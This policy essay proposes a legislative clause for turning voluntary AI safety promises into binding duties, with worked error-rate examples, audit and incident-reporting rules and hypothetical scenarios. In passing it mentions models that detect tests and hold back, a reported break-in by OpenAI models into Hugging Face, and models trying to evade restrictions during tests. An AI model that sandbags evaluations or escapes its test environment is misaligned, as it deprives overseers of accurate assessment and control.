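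The usual protection is to make the experts explain their decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. A conversion clause could go further by making the experts answer the same questions about every model, such as what a criminal could do with it that was impossible before. Companies could then predict later decisions from earlier ones, as lawyers do with court judgments, though the first few companies would still face real uncertainty.

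### Combining several measures

A measure can flag a harmless model (a false alarm) or clear a dangerous one (a miss). Suppose a regulator has three measures with independent errors, each with a 10% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate. The clause could bind a company when at least one measure flags its model, when at least two do, or only when all three do.

- **Any one:** a harmless model escapes only if all three measures clear it, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. A dangerous model escapes only if all three miss it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time.
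- **Two of three:** the false-alarm rate is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, and the miss rate is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%.
- **All three:** the false-alarm rate is 0.1³ = 0.1%, and the miss rate is 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%.

The table applies these rates to 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmless models flagged, out of 90 | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 |
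|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 10% | 30% | 9 | 3 |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 2.7% | 24.4 | 0.3 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| All three | 0.1% | 65.7% | 0.1 | 6.6 |

Requiring any two of three measures to be met produces fewer false triggers and fewer missed ones than relying on a single measure, provided the measures fail independently. In practice they don't, because one cause can defeat several of them. A model that recognises when it is being tested may hold back on every test. A very efficient training method lowers both compute and cost, which Casper and colleagues acknowledge are correlated.

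Suppose all three measures miss the same 20% of dangerous models, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each measure then misses 30% overall. The "any one" rule misses 20.2% of dangerous models, compared with 2.7% if all misses were independent, while "two of three" misses 23.4%, compared with 21.6%. A legislature that chose "any one" for its very low miss rate would lose most of the benefit it expected.

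The remedy is to choose measures that fail for different reasons, such as training compute, a test of cyberattack skills and the number of businesses that use the model. Only compute is available before training, however, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer learns a model's impact only after release. A rule that requires two of the three measures therefore could not flag a model before training. If the law is meant to protect against accidents during training, compute alone has to be enough to trigger the duties for that stage.

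### Choosing which error to risk

Choosing between these rules means deciding which error is worse. Let p be the chance that a model poses a serious risk, F the cost of binding its developer needlessly, and M the cost of failing to bind it when the risk is real. Binding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and failing to bind has an expected cost of p × M. The law should therefore bind when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

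p > F / (F + M)

If leaving a commitment voluntary when the risk is serious would do nine times as much harm as making it binding when the risk is not, the law should bind whenever the chance of serious risk exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, the law should bind only when that chance exceeds 50%.

In the example with independent errors, a model has about an 8% chance of being dangerous if exactly one measure flags it, and a 64% chance if exactly two do. If M is nine times F, the cut-off is 10%, so the law should wait for a second flag. If M is 12 times F, the cut-off falls to 7.7% and one flag is enough. That small change in M would raise the number of harmless models under the duty from about 3 to 24.

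The two sides will then argue about F and M. Companies will emphasise delays and lost sales, which they can document. Their critics will emphasise disasters, whose harm nobody can estimate well. But legislatures are better off debating this than test scores, because the question is how much harm the public will accept, and in exchange for what. The answer also still applies when a new model comes out.

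A legislature can also reduce F by choosing a cheaper duty. Suppose failing to act on a dangerous model would cost $900 million. If a needless audit costs $9 million, requiring one is worthwhile once the chance of serious risk exceeds 1%. If a needless ban on release costs $300 million, the chance has to exceed 25%. (An audit would probably prevent less of the harm than a ban, so the real gap is narrower.)

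The rule also helps when experts can't agree on a measure. Each expert could publish an estimate of p, and the law would use the middle one, so they would not have to agree on their reasons. If five experts put the chance at 2%, 5%, 12%, 20% and 40%, the middle estimate is 12%, and a law with a 10% cut-off would bind the company.

### Duties that need no measure of capability

An auditor doesn't need to score a model's intelligence to check whether the company tested it and fixed the problems it found. Nor does a company need such a score to report that its model broke into somebody's computers. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Governor Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, say that incident reporting can reveal harms regulators never thought to list, and that companies have little to report unless something goes wrong. They would start with a narrow definition of an incident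 and widen it later, because too many trivial reports can hide the serious ones.

The obvious objection is that a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

When no measure is agreed, a law could require an auditor to give an opinion on whether the safeguards are adequate. Financial auditors already judge whether a company's accounts give a fair picture without reducing that judgment to a single number. Auditors of AI safeguards might disagree, and a company could choose a lenient one, so the regulator should approve auditors and be able to order a second opinion. The AI Office has held a workshop on who should qualify, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent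 external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

Incident reports also have gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require reports of future ones. A clause should therefore require reports of escapes from a test environment, whether or not they cause damage.

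Companies may also fail to report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with compulsory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of bad reactions to vaccines, and suggest legal protection for those who report. The clause could penalize hiding an incident more heavily than having one.

### Covering companies by what they spend

A law also has to specify which companies it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing this on the company instead of its models. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

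They compare AI companies to banks. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates many banks as institutions. An AI company can likewise create risks that no rule about a particular model would cover, such as letting a spy steal a training method. Companies' budgets also change more slowly than their models and are easier for legislators to follow.

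A spending threshold also doesn't discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities in their models. Unlike the revenue test in California's SB 53, it would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products to sell.

A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its research among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier. A company could more easily argue about which spending counts. The sample text covers research that aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so the parties could again end up disputing capability. Counting all spending on general-purpose models would be cruder but easier to audit.

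Small companies are a harder problem. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general thresholds based on company size, because a small developer can build an influential and risky model, as they think DeepSeek did. They are partly concerned about measures such as the number of employees, which would miss some AI companies and catch large firms in other industries. A threshold based on spending on AI research would avoid that mistake but still miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build.

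Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would need special rules anyway, because the newest risks will probably appear there first. That justifies using spending as the main test of coverage but not excluding every smaller company, so a regulator should also be able to add one by publishing its reasons.

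### Collecting data first

The law could at first require companies only to report data, which a regulator would use to develop a measure. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal AI standards centre define frontier models based on relevant capabilities. The centre would need data that only the companies have. Casper and colleagues describe how such a report could cover compute and cost, listing each activity, its purpose, the calculation behind the figure and a justification for any estimate or exemption.

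Companies would supply the evidence for rules that will later bind them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter arguing that the AI Act's most demanding duties already rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. A data stage needs the same capacity, including a right to inspect records.

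Data on rare harms may also be too scarce to validate a measure. If the regulator knows of ten dangerous models and its measure missed three of them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level. The regulator could learn faster from more common events, such as models trying to get around restrictions during tests. If the measure missed 30 of 100 such events, the range would narrow to 21% to 40%. But the regulator would then have to assume that a measure that predicts small failures also predicts large ones.

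A data stage can also delay a decision indefinitely, so it should have an end date. The EU will not use readings from fuel meters in new cars to adjust manufacturers' results until at least nine years after the first meters were installed. Kolt and colleagues compare waiting for complete information to responding late to a pandemic. Closing borders is most effective before a disease has spread, when people know least about it, and much less effective by the time the evidence is available.

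### A date that does not wait for agreement

The law could state that if nobody has agreed on a measure by, say, 1 January 2029, duties start anyway. The EU did something similar when it replaced a flexible start for its high-risk rules with fixed dates. A Council of the EU (2026) paper records Denmark's support for "definitive deadlines".

If the duties depend on a measure, starting them before one is agreed is pointless, because nobody can tell who is complying. A fixed start date can also discourage agreement, because supporters of strict rules gain by blocking a compromise if the default duties are harsh, and companies gain by blocking one if the duties are mild.

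Both problems are smaller if the default duty needs no measure and agreeing on one would save everyone work. Suppose the default is a full audit of every model. Once the parties agree on a measure, only the models it flags need a full audit. In the example above, a two-of-three rule would flag about 10 models out of 100, so companies would avoid about 90 audits and the regulator would have about 90 fewer reports to read. Supporters of strict rules might still prefer the default, but they would have to explain why harmless models need full audits.

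### An illustrative clause

The signatories of the September 2026 White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors. The hypothetical clause below shows how a legislature could convert a fuller version of that promise into law.

1. **Coverage.** This clause covers any company that, together with related companies, spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year. The regulator may add a smaller company by publishing its reasons.
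2. **Promise.** A signatory will have an independent auditor publish findings on each model within 30 days of its release. The findings must include an opinion on whether the company's safeguards are adequate.
3. **Data.** From 1 July 2027, each covered company must report every three months which models it released and which have published audits. It must also report what share of the computing power it uses to run AI goes to audited versions. The regulator may inspect its records.
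4. **Review.** On 1 March 2028, and on every 1 March after that, the regulator starts a review of the previous year's releases, beginning with those of July 2027. By 1 May it must publish a finding on each covered company. A company fails if any release lacks an audit, or if it has not signed the promise.
5. **Result.** Ninety days after a company fails, the promise becomes a legal duty for that company. Each later release without an audit can bring a fine of up to 3% of annual turnover. If two companies fail in the same review, the duty binds every covered company.
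6. **Missed review.** If the regulator has published no finding on a company by 1 May, the duty binds that company on 1 August unless it certifies that it kept the promise. A false certificate can bring the same fine.
7. **Replacing the measure.** The count of audited releases exists to show how much of the AI that a company runs has had an independent audit. It has stopped working if a company audits every release but audited versions use less than 80% of its computing power for AI in two consecutive quarters. It has also stopped working if a panel of outside experts says so in a published opinion. The company must then publish an audit of everything it runs every six months, until the regulator publishes a better measure with reasons. A new measure applies only to later conduct.

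The clause does not require anyone to measure how capable a model is. If reliable measures become available later, the legislature could use them to require a stricter audit for some models.

The last paragraph follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues that lawmakers should be able to replace a measure as well as change its value. Changing the value is enough when the measure still works but the value is out of date. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting a compute threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. A count of releases would need to be replaced if companies stopped making distinct releases, because no new value would make it work.

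### The clause in three cases

**All comply.** Six covered companies sign the promise and release 20 models in the second half of 2027. All 20 are audited on time, and the regulator confirms this on 20 April 2028. No binding duty follows, but the companies keep reporting data and face another review in March 2029.

Suppose one of the 20 audits found the company's safeguards inadequate. The company would still pass, because it promised to publish the auditor's opinion and did so. Customers and regulators would at least know about the problem. A stricter clause could give the company 60 days to fix it, but the company would then have more reason to pressure its auditor.

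In this example, one of the six signatories fails by releasing four models and publishing audits of only three. The regulator publishes its finding on 20 April 2028, and the duty binds that company from 19 July. The other five remain under the voluntary promise.

The company may argue that its fourth model was only an update of the third. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that new models are hard to distinguish from updates, since developers often build models by modifying or combining older ones. The regulator could count anything the company announces under a new name as a new model, but companies might then stop using new names.

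**The measure becomes useless.** In January 2028 another company releases a model and publishes its audit, then improves the model every week without announcing a new release. It has still audited every release it announced, but its quarterly reports show that the audited version used 55% of its computing power for AI in the second quarter and 20% in the third. Because both figures are below 80%, the company must now publish an audit every six months covering everything it runs.

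The regulator could replace the count with a rule like one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for disclosure. The company would report at regular intervals and whenever it made a decision likely to substantially increase its AI's capabilities. If the regulator did nothing, the six-monthly audits would continue, so the company would gain nothing by delaying the replacement. The company could try to stay above 80% by running the audited version on pointless work, but that would be expensive, and the panel could declare the measure broken without waiting for the figure to fall.
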